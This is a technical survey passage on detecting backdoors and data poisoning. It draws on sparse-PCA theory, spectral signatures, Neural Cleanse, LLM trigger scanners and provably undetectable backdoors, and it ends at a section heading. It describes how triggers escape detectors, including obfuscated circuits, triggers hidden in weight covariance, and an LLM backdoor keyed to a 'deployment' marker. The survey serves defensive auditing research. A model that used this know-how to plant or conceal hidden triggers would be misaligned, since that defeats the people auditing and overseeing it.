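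Yi, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *More Supervision, Less Computation*, worked out how the gap closes as labels become more reliable. They studied two equally large groups whose means differ in k coordinates. Each label is correct with probability (1 + α)/2, so α = 0 means that the labels are worthless and α = 1 that they are perfect. Up to constants, the smallest detectable squared distance between the means is the smaller of

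- √(k log d/n) and k log d/(α²n) with unlimited computation, and
- k/√n and k log d/(α²n) for fast algorithms.

The lower bound for fast algorithms applies to statistical-query algorithms. The term with α comes from comparing the labelled means. With d = n = 10,000 and k = 25, labels start to help fast algorithms when about 65% of the labels are correct, and the gap disappears at about 69%.

An auditor might also label a few samples by hand as carrying the trigger or not. *Semi-Supervised Sparse Gaussian Classification* (Azar and Nadler, 2024) studies this mix of labelled and unlabelled data, again with two equal groups. With too few labels, the gap remains. But there is also a range in which a fast algorithm succeeds by combining the two kinds of data, although low-degree evidence suggests that no fast algorithm could succeed with either kind alone. For example, if k grows like d^0.4 and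 the number of unlabelled samples like k^1.5, the paper's method needs a third fewer labelled samples than one that ignores the unlabelled data.

Comparing class means doesn't help detect a trigger whose shift changes sign at random between samples, because the shifts cancel. *Efficient reductions from a Gaussian source with applications to statistical-computational tradeoffs* (2025) proves a related result for regression. If the response depends on the size of a sparse combination of coordinates but not on its sign, fast algorithms need about k² samples, while about k are enough with unlimited computation. The proof assumes a hardness conjecture and covers only small k.

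### When coordinates are correlated

Defenders of the hardness results can reply that labels may not be enough when the coordinates are correlated. In sparse linear regression, each sample x comes with a number

y = βᵀx + noise,

where only k of the d coefficients in β are nonzero. Buhai, Ding and Tiegel (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps for Improper Learning in Sparse Linear Regression*, consider Gaussian inputs with an unknown covariance and ask for accurate estimates of βᵀx. Exhaustive search needs about k log(d/k) samples. They give evidence that fast algorithms need roughly k², or d if that is smaller. Without further assumptions, no known fast algorithm manages with far fewer than d samples.

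The evidence is a reduction from sparse PCA with a negative spike, where the covariance is I − θvvᵀ and the data vary less than usual along v. The direction v has k + 1 nonzero entries of equal magnitude, one of which is the first. To test for such a spike with a regression algorithm, one can proceed as follows:

1. Use the first coordinate of each sample as y and the remaining coordinates as x.
2. Run the regression algorithm.
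3. Report a spike if its predictions are clearly different from zero.

On clean data, the first coordinate is independent of the others, so the best prediction of it is zero. If θ is 1, every sample's projection onto v is exactly zero, and the first coordinate equals a signed sum of k others. A good regression algorithm must then predict it accurately. To avoid this exact relationship, the main reduction uses θ = (k + 1)/(k + 2). The nonzero regression coefficients are then ±1/2, and the other coordinates explain about half the variance of the first.

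The noise in y still differs between the two cases, with variance 1 without a spike and 1/2 with one. Buhai, Ding and Tiegel remove this difference by placing a clean and a spiked data set side by side in an unknown order and using the sum of their first coordinates as y. The noise is then the same in either order, but the predictions are closer to the first coordinate of the spiked set. A tester with only one data set can generate clean ones for the comparison.

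Distinguishing individual relevant coordinates from noise takes about k² log d samples, because each one's covariance with the first coordinate has magnitude only 1/(k + 2), while sampling noise is about 1/√n. For k = 25 and d = 10,000, this is roughly 6,700 samples, compared with about 150 for exhaustive search. The LASSO, a standard fast method for sparse regression, also succeeds on these data with on the order of k² log d samples. It would need only about k log d if the spike were positive.

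The result assumes that negative spikes are hard to detect with fewer than about k² samples. Buhai, Ding and Tiegel support this assumption with low-degree and statistical-query bounds. They could not base their result on planted clique because the available reduction requires θ to tend to 0, while their result needs θ close to 1.

However, this reply does not show that a learnable trigger can stay hidden. If fast algorithms can't learn a relationship from fewer than k² samples, then training can't either, and there is no backdoor to detect. An ordinary trigger also shifts the mean of each coordinate it changes, however the coordinates are correlated, so comparing class means still detects it. The hard regression problem instead describes a behaviour that depends on a particular combination of natural coordinates that almost cancel.

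Later work suggests that this cancellation is important. *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (2025) makes no assumption about the inputs but requires that the relevant coordinates not be a worst-case choice. In the reduction, the relevant coordinates are exactly the ones that nearly cancel, which would be an unlikely coincidence for a trigger placed without regard to the correlations. *Linear Functional Testing with General Loadings in Sparse Regression* (2026) extends the evidence of hardness from prediction to testing, finding a similar barrier to testing whether a weighted sum of the coefficients has a given value when the covariance is unknown.

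### Catching a trigger when someone uses it

An auditor who cannot find a trigger in advance may still recognise it in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game. The players use a fixed class of functions with outputs 0 and 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
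2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share η of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and must decide which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can sample inputs with their outputs. The class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker. The trigger must be random because an attacker who knew x* from the start could choose an f that already had a special case there and create f* by removing it. The defender could not then tell which function was the original.

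With unlimited computation, a defender can succeed with confidence close to 1 exactly when η is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. This dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The defender relearns the function from about 1/(5η) sampled outputs, few enough that the sample usually contains none of the altered inputs, and uses the result to predict the original function's output on the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the actual output.

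The same strategy runs in polynomial time if a fast algorithm can learn every function in the class to any desired accuracy under any input distribution. Learning therefore lets the defender detect a trigger in a given input. The result doesn't show how to decide whether a data set or a model contains a backdoor when no triggered input is available.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. For uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues' defence evaluates the tree once and raises an alarm if the input reaches a very deep leaf. If the trigger x* reached a shallow leaf in both the original and the backdoored tree, the two trees would differ on too many inputs, so at least one of the leaves must be deep. Random inputs rarely reach deep leaves in the original tree. If it has 1,000 leaves,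 fewer than 0.1% of inputs reach one at depth 20 or more.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can obfuscate a general polynomial-size circuit so well that no fast defender can detect the backdoor noticeably better than chance. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce this construction, though they think trained networks could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also suggest that access to the training process might make defence feasible again. Kaneko argues that the negative result does not apply to poisoning, because an attacker who can only supply labels cannot choose the function, so every rule they can install is learnable. This argument does not cover backdoors placed directly in the weights.

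### Planted and natural features

An auditor who could list every feature a model has learned would still have to decide which ones someone had planted. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the auditor cannot do this without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto cat pictures in the ImageNet collection and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the model more likely to answer "cat". Nothing in such a data set is mislabelled, and cats in hats could easily occur in an untampered one. Tennis balls work as a trigger for the class "tennis ball" even when nobody has tampered with the data.

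Later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most known types of injected backdoor have natural counterparts in clean models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls these natural vulnerabilities a primary concern because a detector may report them as backdoors.

The Gaussian spike model avoids this problem by assuming a clean reference. For real data, choosing that reference may be harder than finding the pattern.

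Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with the feature improves the model's performance on other examples with it. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, so they see no reason for a defence to single out the planted one. To estimate strengths, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of a small image collection and fitted a linear formula for the effect of each training example on each prediction. In the resulting table of effects, the poisoned examples form a block with an unusually large sum. Finding the best block is NP-hard in general, so they use a local search with many random starts.

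The assumption held in seven of their eight settings. In the eighth, 5% of the examples carried the trigger, and models trained on half the data learned it so well that further examples made no difference. Training on only 30% of the data made the trigger stand out again.

Manoj and Blum assume instead that the auditor knows the set of possible triggers and that none of them changes an input's true class. The auditor looks for a classifier that fits the data and gives the same predictions when any possible trigger is added. If such a classifier exists for clean data, enough poisoned samples make it impossible to do both, because their labels contradict those of similar inputs without the trigger. A large error after the search therefore reveals tampering, and a small one means the auditor has a classifier that resists the trigger.

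This search can be slow, but Manoj and Blum note that it is fast for linear classifiers if the possible shifts form a bounded, symmetric, convex set. Bounded shifts of k coordinates do not form a convex set, but replacing the set with its convex hull does not change the worst case for a linear classifier, so the result covers sparse triggers too. On real data, the approach could raise false alarms, because there may be no classifier that withstands every possible trigger even when the data is clean.

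An auditor who only wants a safe model may not need to separate planted features from natural ones. Christiano and colleagues describe work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) on fast methods that correct a model's outputs without determining whether it has a backdoor. The methods' guarantees cover functions that are close to linear or polynomial.

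## Real images, text and learned features

The Gaussian spike model treats the coordinates of clean data as independent and equally noisy. But neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and text represented as word counts is mostly zeros. Some of these differences break the fast tests, while others help the auditor. Most practical detectors examine the features a trained network computes from the data rather than the raw data itself.

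### Correlated pixels

Kumar and colleagues studied data with an unknown covariance matrix, assuming only that the direction v with the largest variance is k-sparse and that every perpendicular direction has at most 90% of that variance. For any sample size of at least order k² log d, diagonal thresholding selects none of the right coordinates for some of these covariance matrices, with probability at least one half. The same is true of covariance thresholding. These failures are surprising because the usual spike model gives all the perpendicular directions the same variance, and lowering some of those variances should only make v easier to find.

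Diagonal thresholding fails when some untouched coordinates are noisier than the touched ones. Suppose k = 25 and θ = 1, so the variance is 2 along v and 1.04 in each touched coordinate. If 25 other, independent coordinates each have variance 1.5, the method selects those instead.

Covariance thresholding fails because it can remove small negative covariances that cancel larger positive ones. For example, each coordinate in a block of 400 untouched coordinates might have a covariance of 0.03 with about 100 others in the block and −0.01 with the remaining 300. The positive and negative entries cancel, and if their arrangement looks random, no direction within the block has a variance above about 1.7. With 40,000 samples, the noise in each entry is about 0.005, so a cutoff of 0.02 seems sensible, but it removes the negative entries and keeps the positive ones. After thresholding, the block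 has an eigenvalue of almost 3 above its diagonal, while the spike contributes only about 1, so the method reports a direction inside the block.

The fast algorithm of Kumar and colleagues described earlier, a restarted version of the truncated power method, avoids this problem. It drops small entries only from its current vector and leaves the covariance matrix intact, so the positive and negative entries still cancel. In experiments with 1,000 coordinates and k = 8, it was the only method tested that consistently came close to v for all sample sizes and covariances. The experiments reused all the samples in every step, but the proof requires fresh samples each time. The slower semidefinite relaxation also handles such covariances.

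Neither method is enough for an auditor with a set of photographs, because both require v to be the direction with the largest variance. In photographs, that direction is usually something like overall brightness, which involves nearly every pixel. The auditor could remove the natural directions one at a time and look for a trigger in what remains, but Kumar and colleagues show that this can go wrong even when the natural directions are sparse. In their example, the two leading directions use the same two coordinates. Removing a very close, three-coordinate approximation of the first leaves a matrix whose leading direction involves all d coordinates.

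These failures matter most to an auditor without a clean reference. An auditor who knows the clean variances can compare each coordinate's variance with its clean value. Correlations between coordinates don't invalidate this version of the diagonal test, because the union bound doesn't require independence.

Correlations can even make a trigger easier to detect. If a pixel's neighbours predict 90% of its variance, the auditor can subtract the prediction and examine the remainder, which has a standard deviation of only 0.32. A trigger that touches the pixel but not its neighbours still shifts the remainder by the full amount, so the shift is about three times as large relative to the noise. In the earlier example with 1% poison, the variance test could then detect an amplitude of 0.57 instead of 1.8. The trigger's effect also stays sparse, because each touched pixel affects only its own remainder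 and those of its neighbours.

Predicting each pixel from its neighbours helps much less in detecting a smooth patch, because the patch shifts the neighbours too and the prediction accounts for most of the change. Correlation between pixels therefore tends to make scattered triggers easier to detect and smooth patches harder, provided the auditor has enough clean images to learn the predictions. The calculation is somewhat optimistic because edges in photographs occasionally cause large prediction errors, which make variances harder to estimate.

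### Uneven noise

Pixels also differ in variance. An auditor who knows the clean variances can remove these differences by rescaling the coordinates. The problem is harder when the noise differs between entries of a matrix in a way that rescaling can't remove.

De and Kunisky (2025), in *Computational and statistical lower bounds for low-rank estimation under general inhomogeneous noise*, analysed this case for the spiked Wigner model introduced earlier, with an N-by-N matrix. When all the noise has variance 1, the largest eigenvalue detects a spike once its strength β exceeds 1. With uneven noise, the corresponding threshold is

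β* = √(N/λ₁(Φ)),

where Φ is the matrix of reciprocals of the noise variances and λ₁(Φ) is its largest eigenvalue. For example, suppose that the noise has variance 1 between coordinates in one half of the matrix and variance 4 everywhere else. The threshold is then about 1.36, compared with 1 if all the noise had variance 1 and 2 if it all had variance 4.

The best known fast method for this problem divides each entry by its noise variance, not its standard deviation, then corrects the diagonal before computing eigenvalues. Other researchers proved that it succeeds above β* when the variances form a fixed number of blocks. De and Kunisky proved that low-degree polynomials fail below β* for much more general variance patterns. If the variances stay between fixed positive bounds, this failure extends to any degree that grows more slowly than N.

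The threshold for polynomials doesn't depend on the share of the spike's coordinates that are nonzero. But when this share is small enough, an exhaustive method succeeds at some strengths below β*, so the gap persists under uneven noise. De and Kunisky omit the calculation for the exhaustive method, which they describe as straightforward. Their result concerns spikes that touch a fixed share of all coordinates, so it is evidence of a gap for wide triggers but not for triggers on far fewer than √d coordinates.

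### Small changes throughout the data

Image compression and rounding change nearly every pixel slightly. In *Sparse PCA*, d'Orsi and colleagues asked how well the fast methods withstand an adversary who can likewise change every entry of the data table, but only slightly.

Changes of around 1/√n per entry, ignoring logarithmic factors, can defeat diagonal thresholding, covariance thresholding and ordinary PCA followed by thresholding. With 10,000 samples, this is about 0.01 standard deviations. These small changes can add up because each empirical variance averages thousands of values. If processing moved every value in a column 0.02 standard deviations towards the mean, the column's variance would fall by about 0.03. In the earlier example with d = n = 10,000, a trigger at the diagonal test's nominal threshold raises the variance by the same amount.

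The exhaustive test and the semidefinite relaxation are much harder to fool. If no data entry changes by more than δ, the empirical standard deviation along a k-sparse direction changes by at most δ√k, because the absolute values of the direction's coefficients add up to at most √k. The same bound applies to the square root of the relaxation's statistic. With k = 25 and δ = 0.01, the change in either quantity is at most 0.05, so a variance of 2 could fall only to about 1.86.

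According to d'Orsi and colleagues, the relaxation finds v despite changes of up to a constant times

√(θ/k)·min(√θ, 1)

per entry. For θ = 1 and k = 25, this is 0.2 standard deviations if we ignore the constant, or 20 times what can defeat the thresholding methods. They explain the difference by the relaxation's ability to certify an upper limit on the variance along every sparse direction. A small change to the data can't change these variances much, so it can't invalidate the certificate by much either.

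This robustness does not reduce sensitivity when the spike is too weak for ordinary PCA, which includes the hard region, but it does when there are many more coordinates than samples and θ lies between about √(d/n) and d/n. For 10,000 pixels and 1,000 images, that range is about 3 to 10. Ordinary PCA works there on unaltered data, but d'Orsi and colleagues give low-degree evidence that no fast robust method can match it in general.

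Ordinary rounding is less dangerous than these worst cases. If a pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of 60 grey levels, rounding to whole levels moves a value by at most 0.008 standard deviations. That is close to the harmful size, but rounding errors go in both directions and mostly cancel. Systematic processing differences between the clean reference and the audited data are a bigger concern.

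### Tokens as counts

For text, let each coordinate record whether a particular token occurs in a document, regardless of word order. Suppose an auditor has 10 million documents, 250 of which carry a trigger.

A trigger that is a single rare token is easy to find. If the token normally occurs in one document out of 100,000, about 100 documents in the clean data contain it, with a standard deviation of 10. The trigger raises the count to 350, which is 25 standard deviations above the expected number. One pass over the data is enough to count every token in the vocabulary.

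Now suppose that the trigger is a combination of five common tokens, each of which normally occurs in 10% of documents. If they occur independently, the number of documents that contain any given one of these tokens rises by only 225, from an expected 1 million. This increase is far too small to notice, so the auditor has to count how often several tokens occur together. The table assumes that the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens this common. The fourth column gives the alarm threshold for the excess, set so that clean data cause a false alarm only 5% of the time.

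| Tokens counted together | Expected number of clean documents | Excess from the trigger, in standard deviations | Excess needed for an alarm | Sets to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.24 | 3.9 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.79 | 5.2 | 5.0 × 10⁵ |
| 3 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 1.7 × 10⁸ |
| 4 | 1,000 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 100 | 25 | 8.7 | 8.3 × 10¹² |

Sets of four tokens are just large enough for detection, and sets of five are clearly large enough. An average document contains about 4 million sets of four and 80 million sets of five. At a billion counts per second and with unlimited memory, counting the sets in all the documents would take about half a day for sets of four and ten days for sets of five, compared with about a second for single tokens.

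The search gets much harder as the tokens become more common. If each occurred in 30% of documents, about 24,300 clean documents would contain all five. The trigger would add only 1.6 standard deviations to this number, so even counting full sets of five would not reveal it. Counting sets of nine would reveal a trigger of nine such tokens, but an average document would contain around 5 × 10¹⁶ of these sets.

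The covariance theory doesn't predict these results. A token that occurs in 10% of documents has a standard deviation of 0.3, so adding it to a document that lacks it is a shift of about 3 standard deviations. The five-token trigger therefore has a spike strength of about 0.0011, below the nominal information limit of 0.0016, so even an exhaustive search of the covariance matrix should miss it. Counting complete combinations works because it uses more than variances and covariances. As with patches, the search is much easier if the tokens always form one consecutive phrase, because the auditor only has to count the phrases that occur.

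The independence assumption is unrealistic, though. Suppose 5% of documents are about a topic in which each of the five tokens has a 50% chance of occurring. That topic alone would produce over 15,000 documents with all five tokens, compared with the 250 that carry the trigger. Kumar and colleagues analyzed 10,000 *New York Times* articles with a vocabulary of 20,000 words and found that the four leading sparse directions corresponded to sport, US politics, business, and web and publishing terms. An auditor looking for sparse directions in text would find many like these before reaching a weak trigger.

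The number of touched coordinates k has a clear meaning when a trigger is a fixed set of tokens, but not when it is a writing style. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes backdoors that respond to one fixed sequence, those that require several separate tokens, and those that respond to a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) cites models that respond to ordinary context, such as the current year in their instructions.

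A model may learn a broader trigger than the fixed word someone planted. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. By contrast, models with the language-switching backdoors of Souly and colleagues rarely responded to similar triggers. An auditor who finds a set of inputs that activates a backdoor therefore can't assume it is the set planted in the training data.

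### Why detectors use learned features

A network that has learned a trigger on a few pixels must respond to it strongly enough to change its prediction. Its features can therefore separate poisoned images from clean ones much more clearly than the pixels do.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to build a detector:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
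2. For each class, collect the features that a late layer computes for its images, and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared projection onto this direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, about 1.5 times as many as the largest number thought to be poisoned, and retrain.

They also proved a sufficient condition for the scores to separate nearly all poisoned samples from clean ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned samples have a variance above σ² in any direction. The scores then work if the squared distance between the clean and poisoned means is at least 6σ²/ε. This is a distance of about 11σ for ε = 5% and about 24σ for ε = 1%. The condition is not necessary, so the scores may also work when the means are closer.

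Raw pixels rarely meet this condition. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values each. If every pair of values had a correlation of 0.2, the variance along the direction of overall brightness would be about 615 times that of a single value. At a poison share of 5%, the condition would then require a shift of about 270 standard deviations. Changing one coloured pixel by 3 standard deviations in each of its three colour values gives a shift of 5.2. Tran and colleagues tried their method on raw pixels and found the signal too weak.

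The method worked well on learned features. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and 250 poisoned images were enough to make a network misclassify about 90% of test images with the trigger. The method removed most of the poisoned images, often all of them. After retraining, the network's misclassification rate for images with the trigger was within one percentage point of a cleanly trained network's.

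The spike is easy to see in the singular values of the feature matrix, whose squares are proportional to the variance along the main directions. Poisoned images of planes raised the largest singular value for the class "bird" from 1,194 to 1,613, and poisoned images of cars raised it for "cat" from 1,017 to 1,884. The second-largest values rose by only about 8% and 16%. Clean and poisoned images overlapped on simpler scores, such as the length of the feature vector or its projection onto a random direction.

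The difficulty of sparse PCA largely disappears with learned features, because the pattern in the features doesn't have to be sparse and there may be far fewer features than pixels. With 64 features and 5,000 images, ordinary PCA can detect a spike with a strength of only about √(64/5,000) = 0.11 if clean features have variance 1 in every direction. But the success of spectral signatures doesn't refute the hardness results, because those concern searching for the trigger in unlabelled data, whereas training used labels to create the features.

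Features also have natural directions of high variance, which can hide a weaker signal from the trigger. SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong, Somani and Oh proposed in 2021, first estimates the features' covariance with a method that outliers barely affect. It then rescales the features by this estimate, which shrinks the natural directions. Suppose clean features have variance 9 along one direction and 1 along another, and poisoning raises the second variance to 5. Ordinary PCA selects the first direction. Dividing by the clean variances gives 1 and 5, so the poisoned direction now has the larger variance.

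Later tests of both methods gave mixed results. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that SPECTRE separated clean from poisoned samples on one image dataset but not on another, and that its accuracy never exceeded 50% on a third. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, because the features of poisoned and clean images hardly differed. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code, where backdoors worked every time even with 1% of the data poisoned.

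These failures don't confirm the predicted gap either. In the hard region, a long enough search would succeed where a fast one fails, but when the features of poisoned and clean samples barely differ, a longer search of the same features may not help.

### Searching a trained model for a small trigger

An auditor who has only the model can look for small input changes that alter its output. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) does this for image classifiers. For each label, it searches for the smallest set of pixels, and the colours to give them, that makes the model assign that label to images from all other classes. It then checks whether the change found for any label is much smaller than the rest.

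The method compares labels with one another instead of with a clean reference. In a sample run on a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor, the changes found for the labels had a median size of about 64, where size is the strength of the alteration summed over all pixels. One label's change had a size of about 16. This was below the median by 3.7 times the typical spread, and the program reported that label as the backdoor's target.

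The method needs a few correctly labelled images but none of the training data. It gives each pixel a continuous value for how strongly to change it, then gradually adjusts these values to make the change both effective and small, rather than trying every set of pixels. The model's response guides this search, and a covariance matrix provides no such guidance, so the method's success is little evidence about how hard sparse PCA is.

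The search relies on the trigger being a small, fixed pattern and on most labels being free of backdoors. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that methods of this kind miss triggers such as a change in an image's style. Such a trigger alters many pixels in ways that differ from image to image, so it isn't sparse in the original coordinates.

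### Language models

A language model has far more possible outputs than an image classifier has labels, so checking each output is impractical. Some recent methods instead exploit the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from Microsoft, tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks the candidates by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

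The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models backdoored to write insecure code, a task where the output varies. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and it has no guarantee. It avoids searching over token combinations by getting the trigger from the model itself, so its results don't test the predicted gap.

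Other methods find only the general theme of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a 7-billion-parameter model whose trigger was a special marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top group of candidates was phrases about deployment, but none activated the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method found prompts that ask the model to play an archaic character, which didn't activate the backdoor either. Such results may be enough to warn an auditor that something is wrong, but not to confirm a backdoor by activating it.

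If the auditor already has examples with the trigger, recognising more of them can be easy. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, which express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the experimenters knew the trigger, so the result measures how clearly the model represents the trigger, not how hard it would be to find. The features that recognised the trigger also didn't necessarily control the language switch.

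An auditor may also miss a trigger by checking the wrong direction in the model's activity. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter model with a nine-token Latin trigger that switches its output to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal was perpendicular to the direction that normally distinguishes English from French, and classifiers trained to recognise the language from the model's activity still labelled it English. An auditor who looked only for signs of French would have missed the signal until late in the network.

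Triggered inputs need not be outliers either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that a trigger moved the internal representations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. A detector that looks for unusual activity could easily miss this shift, but comparing the same request with and without the trigger would reveal it.

The experiments of Souly and colleagues are more relevant to the theory because the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant across 72 models as the training data grew, and also when the researchers fine-tuned existing models. The share of training tokens that came from 250 poisoned documents was about 22 times smaller for their largest model than for their smallest. If the share of poisoned documents fell equally, the covariance that a trigger creates between two tokens would fall by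 a factor of 22, while the sampling noise would fall only by a factor of about √22. The signal would become nearly five times weaker relative to the noise, yet the models still learned the backdoor.

This supports the prediction that covariance tests lose sensitivity as clean data accumulate, but it doesn't show that these backdoors were hard to find. Each poisoned document contained 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens after the trigger, so an auditor could have looked for gibberish without searching for the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured whether models learned the trigger and didn't test whether a detector could find it in the data.

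### What a direct test would require

The theory's main prediction is that, at a fixed spike strength θ, the number of samples fast tests need grows roughly like k², where k is the number of touched coordinates, while exhaustive search needs only about k log d. An experiment that checks this directly has to vary k while holding θ fixed. Since θ = ε(1−ε)ka², using four times as many coordinates at the same poison fraction ε means halving the amplitude a.

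No published experiment on poisoned images or text appears to have varied the number of coordinates in a trigger while keeping θ constant. Tran and colleagues used triggers in the shape of a single pixel, an X and an L, which change different numbers of pixels, but they also varied the colours and positions, and didn't adjust the amplitude to compensate. Their detector used learned features, so the number of pixels had only an indirect effect on it.

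The closest experiment uses simulated Gaussian data. Kumar and colleagues kept the number of coordinates at 2,500 and held constant the relative difference between the largest variance and the others, which also fixes θ. They measured how many samples their algorithm needed to find v as k increased. The number rose steadily, and quadratic and cubic curves both described most of the increase. This is consistent with k² growth but doesn't rule out a different power. The experiment tested only one fast algorithm and didn't compare it with exhaustive search.

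A more informative experiment could add scattered patterns to real images and run several detectors on the data, without training a backdoored model. The experimenter would have to remove the shift in the mean and ignore the labels, since either could make the pattern easier to find. For small k, exhaustive search is feasible and would provide the comparison needed to test the theory. For larger k, the experimenter could at least measure how well a test performs when given the pattern, which sets an upper limit on what any search of the covariance could achieve.

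## Auditing network weights for a sparse direction

An auditor who has only a network's weights can still look for sparse spikes. In a layer with d inputs, each hidden unit has a vector of d weights, one per input. If the auditor treats each vector as one sample, the number of samples n is the number of hidden units in the layer. A sparse spike is then a group of k inputs whose weights vary together, and unusually strongly, across the units.

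Someone auditing training data may be able to collect more samples, but the width of a given network is fixed. Many layers also have about as many neurons as inputs. For these layers, √(d/n) is close to 1, and ordinary PCA detects only spikes with θ above about 1.

### A network with random weights

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) connected this problem to backdoors. One of their results concerns a network with a single hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. Each unit is a ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The network averages these outputs and compares the average with a threshold fitted to the data. In an honest network, all the hidden-layer weights are independent draws from N(0, 1). The auditor must therefore decide whether the weight vectors come from

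N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

This setting is exactly the Gaussian spike model. It has none of the mean shifts, labels or natural features that complicate poisoned data. The auditor also has a perfect clean reference, because the honest training procedure specifies the distribution of the weights.

The 2022 paper concludes that, if the planted clique conjecture holds, no polynomial-time test can distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data. This includes tests that run the network on chosen inputs, since anyone with the weights can do that. Because the guarantee comes from Brennan and Bresler's reduction, a test's advantage tends to 0 but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026).

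The network is a proof of concept, not a useful classifier. For inputs of length 1, the average output is always close to 0.40. With 10,000 units, it typically differs from 0.40 by only about 0.006. Eggen and colleagues also note that fitting only a single threshold severely limits what such a network can learn.

The 2022 paper has a more general result, which applies to any classifier, for auditors who can only query the model. But according to Eggen and colleagues, inspecting the weights easily reveals that kind of backdoor. Access to the weights is therefore valuable, even though it doesn't guarantee detection.

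### Checking the parameters

The appendix states the ReLU result for a constant θ, a width proportional to d, and k = d^α with α up to 1/2. But for every α below 1/2, diagonal thresholding detects the spike at these parameters once d is large enough. When n is proportional to d, the efficient threshold k√(log d/n) is about d^(α−1/2)·√(log d), which tends to 0, so a constant θ eventually exceeds it. The appendix cites Brennan and Bresler for the hardness claim, but their theorems cover only θ up to about k/√n.

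This example uses d = n = 10,000 and θ = 0.5. As in the earlier example of this size, the diagonal test can raise an alarm when any coordinate's variance exceeds 1.064. The last two columns give the layer width each test needs, calculated from the formulas in *Sparse PCA* with their constants omitted.

| k | Extra variance per touched coordinate | Chance that the diagonal test raises an alarm | Width needed, diagonal thresholding | Width needed, covariance thresholding |
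|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | over 99.9% | 760 | 600 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 87% | 2,800 | 1,800 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 8% | 15,000 | 6,900 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 6% | 53,000 | 14,000 |

The diagonal test almost never misses the spike at k = 5, but it is nearly useless at k = 25, where its detection rate is barely above the 5% rate at which it flags honest networks. Covariance thresholding might still work at k = 25, since the layer is somewhat wider than the formula requires, but the formula omits constants that could easily change that.

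The asymptotic argument takes effect slowly as layers grow. In the example, k = 25 corresponds to α ≈ 0.35. With the same α and θ, a layer with a million inputs and a million units would have k ≈ 126, and the diagonal test would catch about half of the spikes. With ten million of each, k would be about 280 and the test would catch nearly all the spikes. So the error in the stated parameters does not mean that every such spike is easy to find in a network of ordinary size.

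Even α = 1/2 is not safe when θ is constant, because k is then about √d and Novikov's algorithm runs in polynomial time, though perhaps too slowly to be practical.

The claim of undetectability therefore holds only for θ below the efficient threshold, and only if the planted clique conjecture is true. With 10,000 inputs, 10,000 units and k = 25, that threshold is roughly 0.4. A weaker spike gives an attacker less influence over the network's output, so the restriction on θ limits what an undetectable backdoor of this kind can do.

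No correction appears to have been published. Eggen and colleagues repeat the result for suitable parameters but do not say which values are suitable. For a related test of their own, they write that they have no well-defined range for θ and know only that it should be small.

### Trained weights have no known reference

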